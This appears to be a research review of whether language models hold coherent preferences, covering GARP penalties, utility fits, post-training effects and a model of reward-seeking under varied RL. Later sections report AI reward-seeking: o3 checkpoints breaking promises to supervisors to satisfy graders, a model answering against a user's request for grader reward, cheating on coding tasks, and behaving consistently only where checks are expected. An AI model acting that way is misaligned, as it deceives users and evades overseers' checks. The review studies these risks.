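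Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback taught the models human preferences, including their inconsistencies, while more data and computation helped them answer questions about beliefs correctly. This would fit the fact that trainers can check forecasts against facts but can't check preferences that way. The conjecture is untested, however, and the models also differed in size, data and training method. All of them are several generations old.

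### Training against the violations themselves

Andrews proposes making consistency part of the training objective. A trainer would generate artificial choice problems, measure how badly the model's answers violate the axioms, and subtract a penalty. Nobody would have to label the right answers, because the penalty depends only on how consistent the model's answers are with each other.

For preferences, Andrews uses shopping problems. Suppose a model has $12 to spend on apples and pears each day:

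| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | What the model buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 5 pears | $9 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 5 apples, 2 pears | $9 |

On Monday the model could have bought Tuesday's basket and had $3 left, so its choice reveals a preference for Monday's basket. On Tuesday its choice reveals the opposite preference. Together, the two choices violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which says that if a chain of choices reveals basket A to be at least as good as basket B, the agent must never choose B when A would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy GARP if and only if they are consistent with maximizing some utility function that always increases with quantity.

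GARP either holds or fails, but a trainer needs to know how badly the choices violate it. Afriat's efficiency index measures this as the largest share of the budget at which the contradictions disappear. Here each rejected basket cost $9 out of a $12 budget, or 75 percent. If we count a basket as affordable only when it costs less than 75 percent of the budget, neither choice reveals a preference. The index is therefore 0.75, and the penalty is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

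A trader could exploit these choices if the prices kept alternating. Each day the trader would pay $9 for the basket that the model would choose the next day, then sell it to the model for $12. Economists have proposed indices based on how much money such a trader could extract. These are positive exactly when GARP fails, but they can jump after a tiny change in what the model buys, so they are less convenient for training. Afriat's index changes smoothly but can miss a violation when a rejected basket costs exactly the whole budget. Andrews shows that drawing the prices at random avoids this problem.

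Such a penalty may have little to correct in existing models on simple problems. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment by Chen, Liu and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 had an average efficiency index above 0.997, higher than that of people in similar experiments. Those problems had only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so harder problems might reveal more violations.

Andrews suggests similar penalties for two other kinds of inconsistency. The penalty for inconsistent probabilities is the largest guaranteed profit from a Dutch book. As *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out, a bettor can make that profit as large as they like by raising every stake, so Andrews limits the total stake to one unit. The other penalty is for inconsistent investments under uncertainty, and depends on whether one set of probabilities and one utility function can explain all of a model's choices. A model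 could pass separate tests of its beliefs and preferences and still fail this one if it invested as though it had different beliefs.

If the artificial problems included a swap of A for C, such penalties would discourage the toy trader from making it, even if no ordinary task offered that swap. Andrews suggests having another model search for problems that expose violations, and describing each problem in several ways. To remove preference reversals, a trainer would probably also have to include both choices and prices, since a test that only involves shopping can't detect a conflict between the two.

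In the closest experiment so far, which concerned probabilities, Dragonevskiy trained small models with a penalty for probabilities that allowed Dutch books. The improvement in consistency carried over to a more complex logical pattern that the penalty hadn't covered, and to a new way of wording negations. But a model with 7 billion parameters became nearly consistent partly by giving extreme probabilities to most statements. Preferences allow a similar shortcut, because a model that spent its whole budget on apples every day would satisfy GARP.

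The penalty for inconsistency also doesn't specify which preferences the model should have. For example, it would favor neither of the two investors that Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate, one almost indifferent to risk (β = 0.0001) and one more cautious (β = 0.0045). The model's choices closely matched both targets.

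## Language models' preferences over states of the world

Gambles have stated payoffs and odds, but many of the outcomes an AI agent might have to weigh, such as a new law or a species saved from extinction, have no price. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences over such outcomes and concluded that the larger ones do.

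### One ranking for 500 outcomes

The researchers described 500 outcomes in about a sentence each, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only A or B as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome, so a model that always answered A would count as having no preference between the two outcomes.

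There are about 125,000 possible pairs, so an algorithm picked the ones likely to be most informative. The researchers then fitted a utility function in which each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, another outcome has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84 percent of the time.

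Like Bradley-Terry scores, these utilities can't reproduce a circular preference, so how well they predict a model's choices is a measure of coherence.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples were circular, compared with 25 percent for random choices. Larger models also chose more firmly, and their utilities for gambles were closer to the average utility of the prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

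These comparisons are between models that differ in training data and methods as well as size, so they don't show what made the preferences consistent. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' utilities resemble each other, and they suspect that shared pretraining text is the cause. If that text also explains the consistency, outcome rewards contributed little to it.

Utilities that fit a model's answers to one kind of question well may also fail to match its answers to other kinds. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but it may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. The models that chose one bet but priced the other higher were similarly inconsistent across kinds of question.

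### Strengthening one feature at a time

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, point out that a utility function is easy to fit to choices from a fixed list. They tested whether a model's preferences extend to new outcomes as expected. For example, a model that prefers a decent generator to a parrot should also prefer an excellent generator to the parrot, unless something unusual is going on.

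The researchers took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and turned each into a ladder of seven steps. Step 4 is the original outcome, and a single valued feature gets weaker with each step down and stronger with each step up. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people reviewed them, and the researchers dropped any ladder whose order GPT-5.5 could not reliably recover.

The models under test then chose between each step and each of 30 outside statements, 20 times per pair, with the order of the options reversed in half the trials. Each combination of a ladder and an outside statement gives a curve of seven win rates, so each model produces 3,000 curves. A curve is strictly monotone if it never falls from one step to the next. Here are two examples, in wins out of 20:

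| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Fails | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 |

The second curve fails because step 5 wins one trial fewer than step 4.

The models nearly always recognized the better step when they compared two steps of the same ladder directly. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99 percent of the time. But only 41.3 percent of its curves were strictly monotone. The table also gives the share of curves with a statistically reliable trend across the seven steps:

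| Model | Monotone, reasoning off | Monotone, reasoning on | Trend, reasoning off | Trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Size did not predict consistency here. Mini did better than the larger Standard model in both settings, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, scored 60 percent without reasoning. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, although this isn't an effect of further training. It lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7 percent. The highest score was 80.1 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

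Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning enabled, models averaged 89 percent on ladders about life and species and 39 percent on ladders about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from. This is plausible, but the study had only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom.

### How much the two tests show

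A falling curve can reveal a circular preference. Suppose a model chooses the decent generator over the parrot in 12 of 20 trials, but the excellent generator over the parrot in only 8. If it also prefers the excellent generator to the decent one, its preferences form a circle, and a trader could keep charging it for swaps around that circle. A fall from 18 wins to 17 also fails the test, but it doesn't show a circular preference, because the model still prefers both generators to the parrot.

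The strict measure is also sensitive to chance. If a model's true probabilities matched the passing curve above and each trial were independent, random variation would make the measured curve fall somewhere more than half the time. The real experiment probably had less random variation, because the models ran at temperature zero, where a model nearly always repeats its answer. Still, many of the failures were minor. On average, the closest curve without reversals accounted for 93 percent of the variation in win rates.

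The measure can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that preferred the parrot to every generator would pass. So would a model that always answered A, since each option would win exactly half the trials at every step, though the direct comparisons between steps would detect this. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of monotone curves but the lowest share with a reliable trend, 58 percent, and its average curves were noticeably flat. A flat curve can reflect coherent preferences, since some outcomes may matter more than any generator, but it doesn't show that the preference tracks the feature.

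This makes the gains from reasoning harder to interpret, because all three GPT-5.4 models had fewer curves with a reliable trend when reasoning was on. Flatter curves can't explain all of Nano's gain, since at least 35 percent of its curves must have both passed and shown a trend with reasoning on, while only 25.3 percent passed at all with it off. For the other two models, flatter curves could account for the whole gain.

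Ajayi and colleagues also ran a test that allows for small dips. For each ladder, they fit a simple model, in which higher steps are more likely to win, to 80 percent of the pairings between a step and an outside statement. They then used it to predict the remaining choices. When they compared a trial that a step won with one that a step lost, the model gave the winning step a higher chance of winning 91.8 percent of the time. When they shuffled the steps, this fell to 66.4 percent.

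The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. Models have broad preferences that help predict their choices in new cases, but those preferences are too imprecise to always rank a better version of an outcome above a worse one. Mazeika and colleagues tested their fit on held-out pairs, but those pairs came from the same list of outcomes, so a model could pass that test and still rank an improved version of an outcome below the original.

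An even more demanding test is whether a model's preferences predict anything besides its answers to preference questions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models and found that these utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won.

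Judges compared what a model wrote when the prize was an outcome it ranked high with what it wrote when the prize was an outcome it ranked low. They preferred the former 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. With an explicit plea for effort added, the models' work won 76.8 percent of comparisons, so they were capable of better work. Some prizes did affect quality, since the models' work got worse when winning would fund something harmful. But the fitted rankings, which predicted the models' choices accurately, didn't predict how well they wrote.

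### What post-training adds

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further with several methods together called post-training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to make a chosen answer more likely than a rejected one. The third method, GRPO, is the form of reinforcement learning that compares rewards within a group of attempts.

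The training examples used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually give different answers. In each training set, a fixed share of the examples, from 0 to 100 percent, gave the first group's answer, and the rest gave the second group's. All the models were first trained with supervised fine-tuning, and some were then trained with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order.

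The researchers tested the models on covered questions, which training had included in other words, and on uncovered ones, which it had not. They calculated

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers that match each group. If 70 percent of the examples gave Democratic answers and the model then sided with Democrats 90 percent of the time, training would have amplified the imbalance by 20 points.

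Every sequence of methods amplified the imbalance on covered questions. The amplification was weakest when GRPO came last. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO provides little training signal once a model gives nearly the same answer every time. On uncovered questions, the models moved in the same direction but less far, and making the training examples more one-sided than about 70 to 30 had little further effect.

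The methods also differed in how well they removed a preference the model already had. The researchers started with models that sided with Democrats from 0 to 99 percent of the time. More supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture made all of them neutral. DPO on an even mixture left them close to where they started, and a strongly partisan model needed examples mostly from the other side to become neutral. When training included GRPO, some models didn't become neutral with any mixture. The toy trader was similarly hard to change when it nearly always accepted the losing swap.

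Training can change a model's preferences about subjects that the training data never mentions. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on partisan models' answers to mathematics and general-knowledge problems, and the smaller models' answers to the survey questions shifted toward the partisan models' side. Training may therefore have shaped an agent's preferences about subjects that never come up in its tasks, even if no reward depended on those preferences.

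All of this concerns which side a model takes, not whether its choices are consistent with each other. A model that always sided with one party could still have circular preferences among policies.

### Before and after outcome-based training

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of one model's preferences before and after training on outcomes, scored the same way both times. Chandak and colleagues made such a comparison for forecasts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that no study has tested whether models satisfy GARP, the consistency condition for shopping choices, after training with methods that allow cyclic preferences.

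Ajayi and colleagues tested GLM-4.5 before and after post-training, but they scored the two versions differently. They used the exact probabilities that the base version, which had learned only to predict text, gave each answer, and they counted the post-trained version's choices. Only 10.1 percent of the base version's curves were monotone, compared with 79.5 percent for the post-trained version with reasoning off. However, a fall from 50.1 to 49.9 percent in an otherwise rising curve makes it non-monotone under the first method and would usually go undetected under the second. Although fewer of them were monotone, the base version's curves were slightly closer to a steady rise or fall than the post-trained version's. GLM-4.5 also had several kinds of post-training, so even a fair comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of rewarding outcomes.

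Base models' preferences are hard to test. Liu and colleagues excluded their base models from the analysis because the models chose the first option on at least 94.9 percent of questions, regardless of its content.

In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) avoided this problem by reading the probabilities that models gave to brand names at each stage of training. Most models name Nike when asked for a running-shoe brand but pick Brooks when asked for a recommendation. Across 26 product categories with such a split, the base version of Tulu 3 favored the recommended brand over the famous one 54 percent of the time. That rose to 58 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 69 percent after DPO, then stayed at 68 percent after reinforcement learning. Two other models also changed most clearly at DPO, by 24 and 16 points. But when Parikh sampled answers from one of them, the change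 came at reinforcement learning.

The DPO examples contained almost no brands, so the training changed a brand preference it didn't target. The later reinforcement learning mostly didn't change that preference, which is what we would expect if the narrower answer is right and no reward depended on the brand. But Parikh measured which brand a model picks, and a model's favorite can change without its choices becoming more or less consistent.

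*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) compares models that answer questions about images before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The trained models did better than their base versions when a question used the same prompt format as in training, but their performance dropped sharply when the researchers put the same question in another format.

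### Rewarding the same answer to the same question

Ordinary rewards don't measure whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a reward for giving similar amounts of information in answers to equivalent prompts. This is a loose standard of consistency, because two equally informative answers could recommend opposite things.

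*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards agreement more directly. It trains a system that looks up documents before answering a question. The trainer samples four answers to each of six paraphrases of a question, then rewards each answer based on how many words it shares with answers to the other paraphrases. Calculating this reward doesn't require the correct answer.

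When a correct answer is available, the trainer can reward accuracy too. The researchers tried each reward on a model with 3 billion parameters and tested it on trivia questions. A second model judged how often answers to different paraphrases agreed:

| Reward | Exactly correct | Agreement | Agreement, given the same documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0% | 73.0% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 75.0% | 84.1% |
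| Consistency only | 51.5% | 79.0% | 88.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 81.8% | 89.5% |

Rewarding accuracy alone made the model correct much more often but barely more consistent. When every paraphrase came with the same documents, agreement between its answers fell. Differences of two or three points could be noise, but if outcome rewards generally removed inconsistency, I would expect agreement to rise more clearly, especially on questions where always answering correctly guarantees consistency. Adding the consistency reward improved both accuracy and agreement.

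*The Art of Interrogation* (2026) scores pairs of answers, one to a spatial-reasoning question and one to an altered version of it, and converts the scores into rewards for GRPO. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues list other methods that train models to behave the same way when prompts differ only in an irrelevant cue. They expect developers to increasingly train models directly for coherence.

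Such training would probably have to cover each kind of consistency that a developer wants. A model that gives the same answer to every wording of a question can still have circular preferences, because the wordings all concern the same pair of outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues propose a reward based on their ladders, which would connect choices between different outcomes. But a trainer who rewarded every curve that never falls would also reward flat ones, so a model could get the full reward by ignoring the feature that the ladder varies. An accuracy reward discourages this shortcut on trivia questions, but for preferences the trainer would have to decide how much each improvement should matter.

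## Whether varied training favors one strategy for every task

Rewarding consistency directly improves mainly the kinds of consistency that the trainer measures. An agent could become consistent more widely if training gave it a single strategy for every task, including tasks no trainer had in mind. The candidate that researchers discuss most is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will score highly and doing that, whatever the task. (The grader is whatever assigns the reward, such as a set of tests or a judge model.)

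An agent trained on bug repairs, web research and spreadsheets could learn a separate habit for each, such as reproducing the bug first, checking a second source, and labeling the columns. Or it could learn to guess how the grader will score the result, whatever the task. Practice at guessing what graders check might help with all three tasks, while a habit like labeling columns doesn't help with fixing a bug.

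### Habits against reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, turns this idea into a small mathematical model. It divides an agent's attempts at a task into those in which the agent reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. The expected reward is then

J = p·r + (1 − p)·h

Here p is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, r is the average reward of those attempts, and h is the average reward of the others, which rely on habits suited to the task.

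All three numbers change during training. Reward-seeking becomes more common when r is greater than h. Each approach improves with practice, so habits improve fastest while most attempts use them. What the agent learns in one environment partly carries over to others, and reward-seeking may carry over better than habits.

Reward-seeking isn't inevitable in this model, because a network could in principle get a perfect score from habits alone, by memorizing the best action for every training task without representing reward. In a single environment, *Physics of RL* finds two ways reward-seeking can win out over habits. It can start with a higher reward and become common before the habits catch up, or it can start without an advantage and improve fast enough to overtake them.

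Adding environments tips the balance if reward-seeking carries over and habits don't. The post's equations are more general, but a simple version comes from applying the policy gradient to J while holding r fixed:

change in the log-odds of p = K · p(1 − p)(r − h)

change in the log-odds of h = (1 − p) · h(1 − h)

K = 1 + (N − 1)c

N is the number of environments, and c is the fraction of any change in p that carries over from one environment to each of the others. The habits have no such multiplier because the agent has to learn them one environment at a time.

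As an illustration with made-up numbers, let reward-seeking earn 0.8 on average and the habits 0.2 at first. The agent starts out seeking reward in 1 percent of attempts, and c is one half. With one environment, the initial push on p is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.006, while the push on h is 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.16. The habits therefore learn much faster, and they overtake reward-seeking while it is still rare. With 60 environments, K is 30.5, which raises the push on p to 0.18. Solving the equations gives the highest share of attempts that reward-seeking reaches before the habits overtake it:

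| Environments | Highest share of reward-seeking attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 1.7% |
| 40 | 4.7% |
| 50 | 26% |
| 60 | Over 99% |

In the last row, reward-seeking takes over so completely that the agent hardly practices its habits any more.

A strategy that is rarer at the start needs more varied training to become common. Reward-seeking reaches half of all attempts with 5 environments if it starts at 10 percent, 52 if it starts at 1 percent, and 513 if it starts at 0.1 percent. *Physics of RL* reports the same pattern, with a nearly straight boundary between the two results on a log-log plot.

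The post also simulated up to 10,000 varied environments, with less carrying over between dissimilar ones. Reward-seeking still gained from variety, as long as it had an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the habits. The result depends mostly on those two assumptions. One commenter pointed out that reward-seeking may have drawbacks, and might not be worthwhile if it only works by drawing on the habits anyway. The same commenter noted that arithmetic also carries over between tasks but isn't reward-seeking. So the model gives a reason to expect some general strategy, but that strategy could be something harmless, such as checking one's work.

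### Signs of the trend in real training

In the formula for p, the factor p(1 − p)(r − h) is the covariance between seeking reward and getting it. Biologists use the same quantity in the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies that equation to reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the reward depended on a hidden quality of each action and not on the trait being studied. Training with GRPO still made the trait more common when it was positively correlated with quality, and rarer when the correlation was negative. Any habit that happened to accompany higher scores could spread in the same way, whether it made the agent more consistent or less.

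In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed total amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

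The illustration above shows why this could happen. Variety favors reward-seeking mostly by reducing how much each habit is practiced. If a developer spreads the same computation over 60 environments instead of one, each habit gets a sixtieth of the practice, while the push toward reward-seeking falls only by about half because the environments reinforce each other.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested several checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for reward-seeking. The checkpoints were copies of the model saved partway through a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training.

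A model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set reversed the roles. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking the promise to finish the job. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

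| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

They repeated the test with harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use double quotes. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Behavior changed much less over the run when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so later checkpoints weren't just becoming more responsive to documents in general.

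These results fit the prediction about variety but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues didn't compare more varied training with less varied training. Training longer on the same few tasks might also have made the model better at modeling its grader. *Physics of RL* proposes testing the prediction by giving a model a known advantage from reward-seeking, training it on different numbers of environments, and checking whether reward-seeking can start at a lower probability and still prevail when there are more environments.

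### Switching between specialized habits

A network can also do well on varied tasks by recognizing the kind of task and using the habit that works for it. This possibility fits *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026), which describes a language model as a collection of computations that influence its actions and that particular contexts can activate.

Suppose library X scores higher than Y on websites, Y higher than Z on phone apps, and Z higher than X on data tools. An agent that learns all three choices earns the highest possible reward. These choices are coherent, because a library can be good for one purpose and bad for another. But suppose a new project fits none of these types, and the agent's choice depends on which type the request calls it. A trader could then charge the agent for swap after swap by rewording the project's description. No reward in training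 depended on that project, so the agent was never trained to treat the descriptions alike. The models that chose one bet and priced the other higher may have had a similar problem, with their preference depending on the form of the question.

*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) presents an economic model in which a principal trains an agent in some situations. The agent responds by adjusting its bias, meaning the way its preferences differ from the principal's. It then follows its training in the trained situations and its new bias everywhere else. If the bias must be the same everywhere, correcting it in one situation changes the agent's behavior in all of them. If the bias can vary freely between situations, the agent can adjust it in the trained situations alone, and the benefit to untrained situations disappears. A real network lies between these extremes, because its tasks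 share parameters but it has enough parameters to treat many tasks differently.

The number of environments alone therefore doesn't determine which outcome to expect. Lambert (2026) reports in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that developers now train agents in about a million environments. In the illustration above, that many would let reward-seeking take over from a starting probability of one in two million. But that calculation assumes that half of what the agent learns carries over between any two environments, however different they are. In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) restates the model with the more realistic assumption that both motivations and skills carry over more between similar tasks.

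The similarity of the environments makes a large difference. If the 60 environments form six groups of ten and nothing carries over between groups, K is 5.5 instead of 30.5, and reward-seeking never gets above 1.3 percent of attempts in any group. The agent ends up with separate habits even though its training was just as varied.

Developers' training methods may also favor different strategies for different tasks. *Physics of RL* assumes that the agent trains in all environments at once. But DeepSeek trains separate specialists and then trains one model to imitate them, and Lambert notes that other developers have adopted this method. Each specialist then trains on less varied tasks, and the final model is rewarded for behaving like a different specialist in each context. The final model could still learn reward-seeking if several specialists had learned it independently.

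Reward-seeking can also be one of several strategies that a model switches between depending on the task. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might try to satisfy users in ordinary chat but reason about graders on tasks that resemble its training environments.

If the two kinds of policy earn the same return, the reward favors neither. Policy-gradient training then tends to strengthen whichever was more common at the start, because more of the successful attempts use it. Which kind prevails could therefore depend on what the model learned from text before reinforcement learning.

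### How far a trained disposition spreads

Some dispositions spread well beyond the situations in which a trainer rewards them. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They trained a baseline model on an ordinary mixture of reinforcement-learning tasks. For a second model, they replaced 5 percent of the mixture with realistic conversations and rewarded replies that showed the traits. For a third model, that 5 percent contained only health conversations.

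The researchers then compared the second and third models with the baseline on evaluations that other people had built or that covered different subjects:

| Conversations added | Evaluations | Better than baseline | Significantly worse | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve subject areas | 53 | 44 | 3 | +9.1 points |
| Health only | 19, none about health | 17 | 1 | +11.3 points |

The health-only model even cheated less on programming tasks that had no honest solution. Its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, though it still cheated often. A model trained on the multi-subject conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness instead of the traits did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations. The improvement therefore spread across tasks because of the reward, not the conversation topics.

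This result is hard to explain if training only builds narrow habits, because a habit of being careful about medical claims would not make a model cheat less at programming. But the study rewarded the traits themselves, so it shows how far a directly rewarded trait can spread and doesn't test whether rewarding task outcomes creates one. Coherent preferences may also be harder to spread than honesty, because language models are trained on far more descriptions of honest people, in all sorts of situations, than of people who avoid circular preferences.

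The study also contains evidence that a single trait doesn't account for all of these dispositions. Before running the experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared alignment scores across a range of OpenAI models. On average, a model's rank on one evaluation was a weak predictor of its rank on another (the mean correlation was 0.11), although a single common factor explained 28 percent of the variation. Context also affected scores after training. A prompt telling the model to play a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on health questions by 0.25 and the second model's by 0.12.

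The effect may depend heavily on the model and the data. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but found much weaker effects in other models. They suspect that their artificial conversations weren't good enough to teach the newer models much, and that those models had less room to improve.

### What reward-seeking would make consistent

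If varied training produced a reward-seeker, the agent would have one aim across its tasks, which could remove inconsistencies that training never penalized. For example, a reward-seeking version of the toy trader that understood the payments would refuse to trade A for C, even if training had never included that offer.

An agent that always aimed to satisfy the grader would still choose differently between ordinary outcomes depending on who it thought was grading. For example, whether the late o3 checkpoint kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. Anyone who recorded only whether it kept promises would find no stable preference, even if every choice served the same aim. Højmark and colleagues give a smaller example, chosen for its clarity, in which a user asked for an odd number but the accompanying data described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model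 gave an even number.

A trader could exploit this by controlling what the agent believes about graders. Suppose the agent will pay to swap library X for Y if the grader seems to reward speed, Y for Z if it seems to reward readability, and Z for X if it seems to reward small programs. A trader who invents these graders in turn can return the agent to X and keep three fees. This is fraud rather than a money pump, because the agent's preferences over scores aren't circular. But the agent loses as much as it would to a money pump, and an observer who didn't know about the supposed graders would see circular preferences.

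Penalizing the cycle might not help much. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against a reward-seeker's bad behavior may change only its beliefs about what graders reward in particular settings. If a trainer penalized circular swaps, the agent could learn that this grader checks for cycles. It would then choose consistently wherever it expected such a check, and elsewhere do whatever it thought the grader there would reward. The narrower answer would still hold in a modified form, because the agent would drop an inconsistency only where it expected to lose reward for it.

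Training on one task at a time also doesn't teach a reward-seeking agent how to trade one task's reward against another's. In ordinary use there may be no grader, and the agent might then imagine one or fall back on its habits. If it had sought reward only to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification, it would have no reason to keep satisfying graders that could no longer affect that aim.

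## Whether coherent behavior implies pursuit of a goal

People who worry about coherent AI usually worry about the goals it would pursue. An agent that pursues a goal chooses actions because they lead to certain outcomes, and changes its actions when circumstances change. For example, a coding agent that aims to pass the tests will look for another way to run them if the usual command stops working. An agent can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms without pursuing a goal in this sense.

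### A robot that only twitches

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, describes a robot that constantly twitches. It isn't trying to twitch as much as possible, or to bring anything about. Yet its behavior maximizes a utility function. Write h for the history of everything that has happened so far and a for an action, and let

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot's policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

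The robot scores 1 at every step, which is the maximum. If it twitches left, left and right, it scores 3 in total. A robot that twitched left, right and right would score at most 2, because its second twitch earns nothing.

The same construction works for any policy, including that of the toy trader that pays to go around in a circle. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh made a similar point about rewards. Shah uses the construction against the argument that coherent AI must be dangerous. If every possible policy maximizes some utility function, then we can't predict what an AI will do just from knowing that it maximizes expected utility.

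Most axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem are about lotteries, so they don't apply when each action leads to one outcome for certain. The only requirement left is transitivity. If an outcome is an entire history, an observer can always satisfy this requirement by ranking the history that the agent chose above the ones it didn't.

Shah later described the theorem as a way to summarize choices. If a model's choices among Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes satisfy the axioms, 500 numbers, one per outcome, can replace about 125,000 choices between pairs. Those numbers also determine how the model chooses between lotteries. The theorem doesn't restrict what the numbers can be, and whether an AI is dangerous depends mostly on which outcomes it ranks highest.

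Shah argues that even a twitching robot could in principle be intelligent. It might predict the future accurately and know how to change it, without ever using that knowledge to choose an action. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that depends on what people choose to build. Shah has also written that reinforcement learning with neural networks will probably, though not certainly, produce strongly goal-directed systems. The reasons for expecting this have to come from how people train AI, not from the theorem.

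### Goals as a way to predict behavior

Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's construction but thinks it leaves out a connection. Fernandez considers a system goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximizing expected utility.

You could predict the robot with a computer program that prints "twitch" over and over. A program that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch, and selects those that Shah's utility function rewards would be much longer and predict no better. Assuming a goal does help you predict a chess program. You could work out its next move by going through its code by hand, but it is far easier to ask what you would play if you wanted to win.

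This explains why Shah's utility function seems like a trick. Nobody can write it down without already knowing what the robot does, so it can't help anyone predict what it will do.

Shah answered that the best available way to predict something depends on who is predicting. Many people without technical training can predict their laptop no better than by supposing it wants something, but they shouldn't conclude that it will take over the world. Fernandez has a second version of the definition that avoids this problem, based on whether the shortest program that predicts the system models it as a maximizer. The answer then depends on the programming language rather than on what the observer knows, and switching languages changes the shortest program's length by at most a fixed amount.

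The second version is hard to use, though, because no general method can find the shortest program. Another commenter pointed out that checking whether a system behaves like a maximizer requires working out how it behaves. Anyone who can do that can check whether it would deceive people without deciding whether it has a goal.

### Whether coherence pushes toward goals

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that even if coherence doesn't logically rule out any behavior, as Shah points out, it could still make some kinds much more common, and that this probability is what matters in practice. Grace also argues that an agent isn't necessarily coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its behavior, because the agent may have preferences of its own that conflict with what it does.

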